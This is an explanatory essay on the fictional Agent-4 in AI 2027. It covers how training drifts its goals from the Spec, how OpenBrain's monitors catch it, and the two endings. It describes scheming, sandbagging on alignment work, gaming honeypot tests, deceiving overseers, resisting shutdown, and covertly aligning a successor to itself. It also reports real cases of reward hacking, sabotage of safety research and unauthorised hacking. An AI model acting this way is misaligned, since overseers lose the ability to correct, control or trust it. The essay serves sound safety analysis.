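# Agent-4 in the AI 2027 scenario: how its goals drift from its specification, and what follows

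## What AI 2027 is, and the AI systems that lead to Agent-4

Agent-4 is a fictional AI system in *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a forecast of the next few years of AI written as a story. In the story, a leading American company builds a series of AI systems that take over more and more of its research. The company is called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4's goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it, and the story has two endings, which depend on what people do when they find signs of this.

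The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI, published the story on 3 April 2025. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and left in 2024 after a public split. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had done safety research and founded an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who specialised in AI chips. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, these four wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo had posted an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in which he predicted models that reason step by step in text and American limits on chip exports to China. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, also notes that the export limits came two years earlier than Kokotajlo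 had said and that the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen.

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* by working forward from the present. It first wrote the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote that, until it reached an ending. It scrapped the draft and started over many times. The foreword credits about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. In each exercise, 8 to 14 players spend four hours acting out the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the mental work of human experts. Play begins in April 2027 of the scenario, five months before Agent-4 appears, because the project considers that the last point at which its forecast is anywhere near robust. These exercises can show how officials and executives might behave under pressure, but they are poor evidence about what an AI would want.

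The foreword gives predictive accuracy as the aim, though the story is full of invented detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland put the aim more carefully, saying the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the large points, such as whether the AIs are misaligned and whether the government steps in, they wrote what they thought most likely, but they thought many of the smaller details improbable. They also could not simply pick the most likely event for each month, because that would leave out drastic events that are unlikely in any given month but likely to happen at some point. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening each month, the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three.

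The plot came only partly from the several research supplements that accompany the story. Lifland said the estimates of computing power went more or less straight into the text. The forecasts of dates and of the takeoff (the stretch from AI that fully automates coding to AI far better than people at every mental task) came later and mainly explained the authors' reasoning.

The AI 2027 team finished the race ending first, as what they considered the most plausible way for events to continue. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. They don't mean the slowdown ending as a recommendation, and they reject many of the choices in both branches, though they think voting to slow down is the better choice.

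The year in the title was the authors' mode at publication, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the April 2025 medians for AGI as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Both moved later over the following months, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts slightly earlier. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the work began, and shifting the whole plot a year later would have taken a lot of rewriting. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one.

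### How OpenBrain trains a model, and what it cannot check

OpenBrain makes its models much as real companies do. A language model is a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers (the weights) that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. OpenBrain first trains the network on roughly an internet's worth of writing, so that it learns, for example, to predict "you" after "Pleased to meet". To predict the words of so many different people, it has to acquire a lot of knowledge and learn to write like almost any author.

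Next the company narrows that range of authors to one character. It is guided by the Spec (short for model specification), a document of goals, rules and principles for the model's behaviour. OpenAI has a real document of this name, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Agent-1's Spec combines a few vague goals, such as assisting the user and not breaking the law, with a long list of specific dos and don'ts. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe one common way to train a model to take on a character. Developers give the model a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, collect its replies, and then train it on those replies without the description, so that it answers as if the description were always there. Other AIs help with the training, and by the end the model has memorised the Spec and can reason about how it applies.

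The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and the training adjusts the weights to make whatever led to high scores more likely. This stage grows as the story goes on. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* estimates that all the training after text prediction took 40% of the computing power a leading company used for training in 2024, and projects 95% for the second half of 2027.

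Nobody writes a goal into the network at any stage. A programmer can read the code of ordinary software and explain why it did something, but nobody wrote the trillions of weights in a model like Agent-3. Researchers therefore have to watch what the model does, guess at the beliefs or aims behind it, and use that guess to predict its future behavior. A model that passes every honesty test may be firmly committed to the truth, may tell the truth because doing so has worked so far, or may tell it only where a grader could catch a lie. The test results would be the same in each case, and the difference would appear later, in a situation the tests did not cover.

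As honesty training proceeds in the spring of 2027, Agent-3 invents data less often, but the safety team cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. To find out, researchers would need mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, advanced enough to read the model's reasoning directly, and in the story they do not have it. AI 2027 describes a model that has internalized the Spec correctly as one that pursues all and only the goals in it and keeps its rules in every circumstance. The classic failure is a model that follows the Spec only as long as doing so serves some other goal.

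### From Agent-1 to Agent-3

OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that are good at AI research, because a company that automates its own research can outpace its American rivals and DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese AI company. AI 2027 measures the effect with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of work without AI help that equal one week with it. The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of turning computing power into ability, and excludes gains from buying more chips. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help.

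| Model | Date in the story | Ability | Copies running | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Fast at well-defined coding problems, poor at long tasks | Not given | 1.5 in early 2026, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost as good as the best human research engineers | Thousands | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Better than the best human coders | 200,000 | 4, then 10 by June |
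| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Better at AI research than any human | 300,000, at about 50 times human speed | About 50 |

Agent-1 takes about 200 times as much computing to train as GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023. It can recall more facts than any person but does badly at video games it has not played before, so it is most useful to people who can break a day's work into small pieces. Agent-2 takes five times as much computing as Agent-1. OpenBrain never really finishes training it, and updates its weights every day with data that the previous day's version produced. Agent-2 has less research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running, than most of the company's scientists. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it could probably copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection, but they do not know whether it would ever try to.

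OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, but China steals its weights in February 2027. DeepCent can then run the same model, and after that any delay at OpenBrain seems to help China.

In March, thousands of Agent-2 copies help produce two inventions that Agent-3 combines. One changes how the model reasons. An ordinary language model passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers, which work on a vector (a list) of thousands of numbers. After the last layer, the model picks the next token. Later steps can use earlier vectors, but a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through that token. This is why current models write out a chain of thought. When reasoning takes more steps than the network has layers, they have to write intermediate results as text and read them back.

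A token carries little information. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each choice carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about the size of one number in the model's internal vector. Agent-3 instead sends the whole vector back to its early layers. If the vector held 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it would take 80,000 bits to store, nearly 5,000 times as much as the token. AI 2027 says the vector could carry over 1,000 times as much information as a token, and calls this medium neuralese. Agent-3's long-term memory also consists of vectors. People can no longer follow its reasoning by reading it, so they have to ask the model for a summary or try to interpret the numbers.

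Hao and colleagues at Meta built a version of neuralese in 2024. AI 2027 reports no known use of it in leading companies' best models as of April 2025, and suggests this is because it makes training less efficient. A model without neuralese can practise predicting every word of a finished sentence at once, since the right text is already there. With neuralese, each step needs the vector from the step before, so training must go through the sentence one token at a time, which leaves much of the hardware idle. AI 2027 predicts that the tradeoff will look much better by April 2027, as methods improve and text prediction becomes a smaller part of training.

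The other invention, iterated distillation and amplification, changes how the model learns. In the amplification step, OpenBrain gives a model, M₀, a hard programming problem and uses far more computing than usual to solve it. It lets M₀ think for a long time, gives it tools, runs many copies in parallel, and keeps only the best answers. In the distillation step, it trains a new model, M₁, to reach answers of that quality quickly and with less computing. The next cycle starts from M₁. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached superhuman play this way, using a search through possible moves as the amplification step. The method has long suited mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. In the story, models have become good enough at judging less clear-cut work that OpenBrain can use the method for many other tasks.

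Agent-3's 200,000 copies do as much as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but the multiplier rises only from 3 to 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain in *Takeoff Forecast* that the other steps of research limit the gain. They suppose that such a workforce writes code about 100 times faster, but researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. They guess that the overall speedup would be 5, close to the story's 4.

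### Agent-4

With coding automated, OpenBrain builds new training tasks to teach what Agent-3 lacks, mainly research taste and large-scale teamwork. The multiplier climbs to 10 in June and 25 in August. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and gets much more training with better learning algorithms. It still needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn a given skill, which in the story is a large improvement on earlier models.

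At a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain makes about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress each week. That is a small gain for 300,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times faster than a person, because they don't have enough chips to test their ideas. OpenBrain uses only 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers in 2027, while the AI Futures Project forecasts that the share for experiments will rise from 14% at the start of that year to 35% at the end.

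Kokotajlo and Lifland put rough numbers on this bottleneck. If every researcher at the company worked 30 times faster with the same stock of chips, each hour of thought would have a thirtieth of the usual computing behind it. They estimate that this would cut the hour's value to 22% of normal, so the company would speed up about 7 times (30 × 0.22). They multiply this by 3 for having many more workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then reduce the result substantially because near-identical copies share blind spots. This leaves a speedup of about 25 times, the story's figure for August.

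The direction of the argument is much more reliable than the number, because the inputs are rough. The authors arrived at the 22% by starting from informal polls, one of them a survey of six safety researchers, and adjusting the results by judgement. Breaking down the same question differently gave 417, which they dropped because it felt too high.

A high multiplier also uses up the available discoveries sooner. At a multiplier of 50, Agent-4 soon nears the limits of its design. The next step is a successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 will largely design. By now OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the work, and they leave most of the supervision to Agent-3, which understands Agent-4's neuralese no better than people understand Agent-3's.

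## How training pulls Agent-4's goals away from the Spec

Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3, which was a helpful, harmless and honest assistant early in its own training. The AI Futures Project attributes the later change in goals to a long period of training that mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. It describes the change stage by stage in the scenario's "Alignment over time" section, and calls the account best-guess speculation about the psychology of language models. Researchers disagree about what goals early AGIs would have, but the project had to pick one answer to write a concrete story.

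In *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo (2025) uses the example of a Spec that contains the line "Always be honest" and asks what training would do to that rule.

### From honest assistant to adversary

In pretraining, the network learns to predict text. Afterward, it can imitate honest and dishonest authors equally well. It understands honesty roughly as well as people do, and its understanding is vague where people disagree. It has no settled character, and it rarely represents itself as an AI unless the prompt mentions this. The AI Futures Project considers it harmless at this point.

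Alignment training then gives the model one consistent character, roughly "a helpful, harmless, honest chatbot trained by OpenBrain". In the scenario this works, and the model would apply "Always be honest" much as its developers meant it. Because the description is accurate, the model also becomes aware of what it is and what situation it is in.

The drift starts with agency training, which is reinforcement learning on long tasks that the model carries out alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Agent-3 has to report on a failed experiment. An honest report scores 0.3. A report that presents the failure as a success scores 0.8 if the grader is fooled and 0 if the grader notices. If the grader notices a fraction p of these misleading reports, they score 0.8(1 − p) on average, which is more than 0.3 whenever p is below 0.625. So even if the grader caught 60% of them, training would still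 teach the model to write them.

Training can produce this behaviour without removing honesty from the model's character. The model's concept of honesty may loosen, so that it no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase, or a claim it is unsure of, as dishonest. The model is also supposed to be helpful and harmless, and training may change how it weighs these goals against honesty, so that it treats a lie as acceptable when a task requires one. The AI Futures Project calls both changes "distortion".

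Kokotajlo adds that a model's beliefs may change while its principles stay the same. For example, the Spec might tell Agent-3 to act in humanity's best interests, and Agent-3 might conclude that humanity would be better off if OpenBrain slowed down. Thinking about this would take time away from its task, and staff who noticed would probably treat it as a bug. Training therefore favours a model that believes the company's work is good for humanity. OpenBrain could leave such episodes out of the training data instead of penalising them, but the model would still score better if it never reached that conclusion.

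Subversion is a different process, in which means become ends. Early in agency training, the model gathers information, accumulates resources and impresses people because this helps it be a good assistant. Working out that connection every time takes computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually weakens the connection. The model keeps seeking information and resources, but now for their own sake.

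The AI Futures Project rates Agent-2 as mostly aligned, with a tendency to flatter and to repeat the company line. It rates Agent-3, by the time OpenBrain puts it to work, as misaligned but not adversarially so. Agent-3 is honest only about things that could be checked during training. It doesn't think much about its long-term goals, and mostly does what people tell it to do. It may already have learned to look as good as possible to the researchers while knowingly ignoring what they intended. If so, more training would change its behaviour but not its goals.

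Agent-4 gets far more of this training, in which huge teams of its copies work together on long tasks. Copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 score the results for both performance and good conduct. Agent-3 sincerely tries to align Agent-4 to the Spec, but it fails for the same reasons OpenBrain's staff failed to align Agent-3. It can't tell success from failure, and the people in charge won't give up much performance for safety. The graders can check only a narrow range of claims. Beyond that, they can reward only what looks honest, and Agent-4 knows well what looks honest to Agent-3.

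Training gives Agent-4 a jumble of drives. The central ones suit an AI engineer and are to write code that works, find problems quickly and avoid wasting computing power. Training has also consistently rewarded curiosity and gaining knowledge and power. The AI Futures Project sums up the collective's wishes as continuing AI research, growing in knowledge and influence, and avoiding being shut down. The collective cares almost nothing about what humans want, just as most people care almost nothing about what insects want. Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned because the collective knows that its aims differ from OpenBrain's and is willing to scheme to achieve them.

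A single copy of Agent-4 doesn't mind being shut down, since copies routinely start and stop during research, but the collective and its larger divisions try to survive and expand. The AI Futures Project compares them to human organisations, which protect themselves because survival helps them achieve their other goals and because organisations that fail to protect themselves tend to lose out to rivals. The argument from competition is weaker for Agent-4 than for companies, which have competed for centuries. It holds only if OpenBrain's training makes groups of copies compete, or rewards them for lasting, often enough to have the same effect.

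### Six guesses about what an AI would want

AI 2027 had to give Agent-4 one set of goals out of the many that were considered. Kokotajlo sorts these into six hypotheses, which make different predictions about the instruction "Always be honest".

If the AI adopts the *written specification*, it tells the truth even when a lie would score better. If it adopts the *developers' intentions*, it breaks the honesty rule when they would have wanted it to, even though they forgot to write those exceptions down. The objection to both outcomes is that training will push the model towards something else whenever it rewards something else. The AI could also adopt an *unintended version* of the Spec or the intentions, which would be a partial success. For example, it might be sincerely committed to honesty but define it loosely enough to allow misleading statements.

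An AI that wants *reinforcement* says whatever would get a high score. The argument for expecting this goal is that an AI with any other aim will sometimes score lower than one that cares only about its score, so training will keep correcting it. Kokotajlo replies that conflicts between other aims and a high score may be too rare to matter in a finite amount of training, and that people rarely become obsessed with their own brain's reward system, though drug addicts come close. He adds that a competent safety team could expose such an AI by offering it a high score for plainly breaking the Spec.

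In the story, Agent-4 develops *proxy goals and instrumentally convergent goals*. A proxy goal is something that went along with high scores in training and that the AI comes to want for its own sake. Kokotajlo illustrates it with an experiment in which researchers trained a very small network to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere near the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network went past it to the top-right corner. "Get the cheese" and "go to the top right, then get any cheese there" had earned identical scores, so the scores gave the network no reason to learn one rather than the other. The second must have been easier to learn, and nobody can yet reliably predict what a network will learn easily. The experiment shows that a network can learn a different goal from the one its training was meant to reward, but not which goal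 a large language model would learn. Following the Spec would also go along with high scores most of the time, so the model might learn to want that instead.

*Other goals* covers everything else, including roles from science fiction, the AI's own moral reasoning, and an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover.

An AI could also combine several of these goals. In a weighted compromise, it always balances them against each other. In an if-else compromise, it switches between them, for example by obeying the Spec wherever it is explicit and pursuing high scores everywhere else. Three of the authors gave the following credences.

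| Goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies or instrumentally convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |

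Each figure is the probability that the goal features prominently in a true account of how an AI at Agent-3's level behaves. Several goals can feature at once, so a column may add up to more than 100%. The estimates differ a good deal. For example, Larsen thinks it very unlikely that the AI would care about reinforcement, while Kokotajlo puts the probability at 50%.

In the AXRP interview of August 2026, Lifland put the outcome that the story depicts at "maybe 10% or 20%", though he said he didn't remember the published figure exactly. He was estimating the chance that the AI comes to value instrumentally convergent goals for their own sake, as its top goal. The 50% to 80% in the table doesn't conflict with this, because that row covers any proxy goal, allows other goals beside it, and concerns Agent-3. In the version Lifland described, the AI has many competing drives, becomes capable enough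 to reflect on them, and adopts instrumentally convergent goals when it tries to reconcile those drives, somewhat as people do in philosophy.

Filan, the interviewer, also asked how the team had decided that alignment would fail. Lifland said they had worked at a whiteboard, asking at each point in the plot what goals the AI had and why. The broad assumption of misalignment mostly reflected the team's median view when it started, and he admitted that such views are hard to shift. He called himself "generally confused" about how likely alignment was to go well. The team had no quantitative model of alignment like the one it built for the takeoff. He has since tried a very simple one, based on how much computing a company devotes to alignment and how well its leaders decide, but he thinks the hard part is estimating how strongly training selects one goal over another. The scenario therefore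 assumes misalignment, and its account of Agent-4's training explains how it could come about.

### What has happened in real models

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of distortion so far, in which language models chose which ship to send on a trading run. The researchers first trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a Charter of egalitarian rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the Charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. In test cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time.

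The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the Charter. The model then followed the Charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it endorsed the Charter about as often as before. Reinforcement learning also weakened the Charter's influence, even though none of the tasks contradicted it. In a model that answered without reasoning first, the Charter documents raised Charter-following by 34% after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning. When the model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the profitable ship.

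This resembles what happens to "Always be honest" in the story, since the model still professes a principle that it mostly no longer acts on. The resemblance goes no further, because the researchers found no sign of a plan to protect the new preference, and a model that changes its priorities after 164 examples is not defending a fixed goal. The preference could also be shifted the other way. A model trained to seek profit did so 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favoured the Charter.

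The scenario also requires narrow bad habits to grow into broad bad aims. The relevant evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking learned in training could spread to wider misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that the effect occurs in realistic training, and names inoculation prompting among the best defences. Developers using this method tell the model during training that the bad behaviour belongs to that context, which can stop it from spreading. They may also be able to postpone the hacking itself. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Deng, Huang and colleagues found that a model's weights changed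 direction much more in training runs that led to hacking than in clean ones. When they confined the updates to directions seen in clean runs, hacking on mathematics problems started later and the model did better at the real task.

Agent-4 also sabotages safety research. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes similar behavior in a simulated AI company. An AI agent learned that its team was about to remove a model's ability to report on itself, despite the agent's earlier objections. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs. The ten other models never did so in 200 runs, though many of them intervened without permission and told the team.

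Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates don't indicate how often such things happen in ordinary use. The test scenario also supplied the agent's history of objections, and the motive was concern for another model, unlike Agent-4's interest in influence. Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the work slightly more often in those runs than in the others, but 20 runs are too few for the difference to mean much. Attempts to train misconduct away face the same problem. In a September 2025 study of training against covert actions, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research had to allow for the possibility that models behave differently when they notice a test.

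Some results favour alignment. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on an earlier failure, in which models blackmailed a simulated user to avoid shutdown.

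In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and made fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though nobody was harmed.

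*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested.

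Mythos 5 acted here a little like the AI Futures Project's picture of Agent-4 as a chief executive who wants results and treats rules as an annoyance. But it was pursuing the task the testers had set, and the published findings don't suggest that it carried an aim of its own from one task to the next. Such conduct also seems uncommon. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts, not including AISI's test. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, and no others as severe. All four happened during security tests in which the model was wrongly told it had no internet access. This kind of search can find harmful actions, but it would miss a model with a hidden goal it had not yet acted on.

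### Whether stories like this one teach AIs to misbehave

AI 2027 is on the internet, so future models may be trained on it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes the worry that a model trained on stories of AIs that deceive people and resist shutdown will learn to act like them. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the effect, said it was still "pretty hypothetical".

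In a blog post, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project says it expects the training that comes after text prediction to shape a model's values much more than the text does. It points out that Claude behaves mostly like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and very little like a film robot. The post also discusses a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained one Claude model on fake documents saying that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks, and another on fake documents saying the opposite. The first model cheated more, but the difference mostly disappeared after further training aimed at behaviour.

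The post also argues that one more story makes little difference among everything written about AI, and that companies could remove such stories from their training data if they proved harmful. It adds that good examples should be able to improve an AI if bad ones can make it worse. A reader objected in the comments that a model may fall back on characters from the text it was first trained on when it faces situations unlike its later training. Agent-4 would often be in such situations.

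Tice and colleagues tested the effect directly by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The training data differed only in its text about AI. One model got ordinary data, and another got data with most discussion of AI removed. About 1% of the third model's data consisted of invented documents in which AIs behaved badly, and the fourth got the same share of invented documents in which AIs behaved well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with a good and a bad option. In one, based on a passage about Agent-4 in AI 2027, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

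| Training text about AI | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the invented documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good conduct | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is the fairer test because the invented documents did not cover its scenarios. Extra stories of misconduct made no difference there, which supports the view that publishing one more scenario does little harm. Removing most writing about AI helped, so the objection holds for that writing as a whole. Examples of good behavior helped most, as the AI Futures Project had suggested they might.

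The project was less accurate about later training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models to be assistants and told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. After that, the model given good examples still made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model given extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, although bad examples added late in pretraining could cause a lasting increase in bad choices.

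Tice and colleagues tested small models on two-option questions, and did not put them through the kind of reinforcement learning on tasks that changes Agent-3 and Agent-4. When Baines and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, most of the benefit of their Charter documents disappeared, though they cite other work in which some effects of training on such documents survived.

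## How Agent-4 is caught, and what each vote leads to

Agent-4 plans to stay useful until OpenBrain lets it design the next model, Agent-5. OpenBrain expects Agent-5 to follow the Spec, but Agent-4 intends to make it loyal to Agent-4 while appearing to follow the Spec. Until then, Agent-4 mostly does what people ask, partly because training gave it a strong impulse to solve any task it gets, and partly because staff would notice if it became less useful and would train that behaviour away. It sandbags, meaning that it does deliberately poor work, on the few alignment projects that might succeed or expose it, and on research that would lead to its own replacement.

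### Why Agent-4 stays, and how it gives itself away

Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from the company's computers, as rogue AIs do in many earlier accounts. Lifland explained why in the AXRP interview, crediting Kokotajlo with the argument. An escaped AI needs chips, and the leading companies control most of them, so the AIs still inside those companies would improve faster. The more machines it spread to, the more likely someone would be to notice and rally people against it. An AI that stays keeps the company's chips and also gains influence. As executives see that it makes better decisions than they do, they let it make more of them, and senior officials do the same. Lifland thought it could take over the company this way, and then the government.

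He thought escape made the most sense for an AI that could not pass its goals on to its successor, since it would lose out either way if it stayed. The AI Futures Project adds that a failed escape might not set the AI back much, because a company in a race might retrain the remaining copies hastily and badly.

OpenBrain has put Agent-3 in charge of testing Agent-4. Agent-3 sets up fake situations in which Agent-4 could seemingly misbehave without being caught. These situations are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well.

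Agent-3 makes more progress by adding small random disturbances (noise) to copies of Agent-4. Noise normally makes a model somewhat worse at its tasks. But a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, needs some of its ability to do so convincingly, and noise can disrupt this effort before it damages the underlying skill. The noisy copies improve on some alignment tasks but not on most other tasks. Agent-4 had foreseen this kind of test and also sandbagged on some unrelated tasks to blur the comparison, but it guessed wrong about which ones Agent-3 would use.

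OpenBrain also has probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. It trained them on many examples of bad behaviour, such as plotting against people. Agent-4 has to think about deception and AI takeover when it does alignment research, but the probes also flag these thoughts when it does other work. The safety team has deliberately made some models adversarially misaligned. OpenBrain's training doesn't fix these models, and its tests don't detect them. The company would therefore probably also miss a misaligned model that wasn't made that way deliberately, but this isn't evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned.

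Less worried staff reply that probes and adversarial tests often raise false alarms, and that Agent-4 can't do much harm while Agent-3 watches it in secure datacenters. The second point is weak, because Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily work, including its cybersecurity, and is far more capable than its monitors. The AI Futures Project estimates that a monitor given 1% of the computing power could check only a tenth of Agent-4's processing, even if it needed only a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4 for the same amount of processing.

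The false-alarm argument is better, but its force depends on how likely scheming seemed beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest model would show the noise pattern one time in five and set off the probes half the time, so that it would do both one time in ten if the two are independent. If a scheming model would do both eight times in ten, the findings multiply the odds of scheming by eight. That would raise an earlier estimate of 5% to about 30%, and one of 20% to about 67%. Neither figure proves scheming, but both are alarming for a system about to design its own successor.

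In reality there might be no such evidence. The AI Futures Project thinks it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4, since it is better than any human at the relevant research and might not need to sabotage much.

### The leak and the vote

The alignment researchers set out their concerns in an internal memo. The safety team wants OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, bring back Agent-3, and have it design a system that people can understand, even if less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. At OpenBrain's speed in August and September, two months of work produces roughly six years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

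In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times, and the public first hears about Agent-4. Congress issues subpoenas, and one American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders call for a pause, and China joins them. The White House worries about misalignment, job losses, and how powerful OpenBrain has become. It expands its contract with the company to set up the Oversight Committee, where officials sit alongside company leaders. It considers replacing the CEO but backs off after employees protest.

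The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The CEO pretends to be neutral and suggests more safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members switching sides would reverse the result.

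### If the committee votes to continue

OpenBrain modifies the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4's goals stay the same, and it becomes more careful.

Agent-4 now has its own alignment problem. It has to give Agent-5 the right goals, but it isn't sure what its own goals are, because its drives conflict and it can't tell which it would endorse on reflection. It puts off most of that question by building Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is to gather power and remove threats so that the Agent-4 collective can later grow however it wants.

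Agent-4 does most of the research openly, because the methods for aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 are much the same as those for aligning it to the Spec. When people ask for explanations, Agent-4 pretends that all of it is too complicated for them to understand. Its main advance is in mechanistic interpretability. It learns how tiny networks function, finds which of its methods still work on larger ones, and then applies them to itself.

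This also makes the next model more capable. Ordinary training improves a network in small steps, so it can get stuck on a mediocre design. It also often produces many narrow rules where one general method would be better. An AI that understood its own workings could, for example, build a perfect calculator into its successor. Agent-5, which arrives in November, is something between a neural network and a conventional program.

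Filan asked in the AXRP interview why Agent-4 should succeed, roughly on the first attempt, at something people had found so hard. Lifland agreed that a problem that is hard for people is probably hard for AIs too. His most confident answer was that Agent-4 puts far more work into it. He guessed that it does at least 1,000 times as much thinking, adjusted for quality, as human researchers would have. It may also be easier to pass on goals that an AI already has than to give it different ones. The AI Futures Project notes that Agent-4 can consider designs that contain copies of itself. OpenBrain has about ten experienced alignment researchers with access to the project, plus many copies of Agent-3 whose judgement they can't trust.

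Extra work helps only if Agent-4 can tell whether the work has succeeded, which OpenBrain could not do with Agent-3. In the story, Agent-4 can tell because it mostly solves interpretability, so readers who doubt that step have reason to doubt Agent-5's loyalty. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, discusses Agent-4's reasons to distrust Agent-5 and describes the plan as an all-in bet on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept its maker's control. If the bet failed, Agent-4 would face a more capable system with other aims, as people do now.

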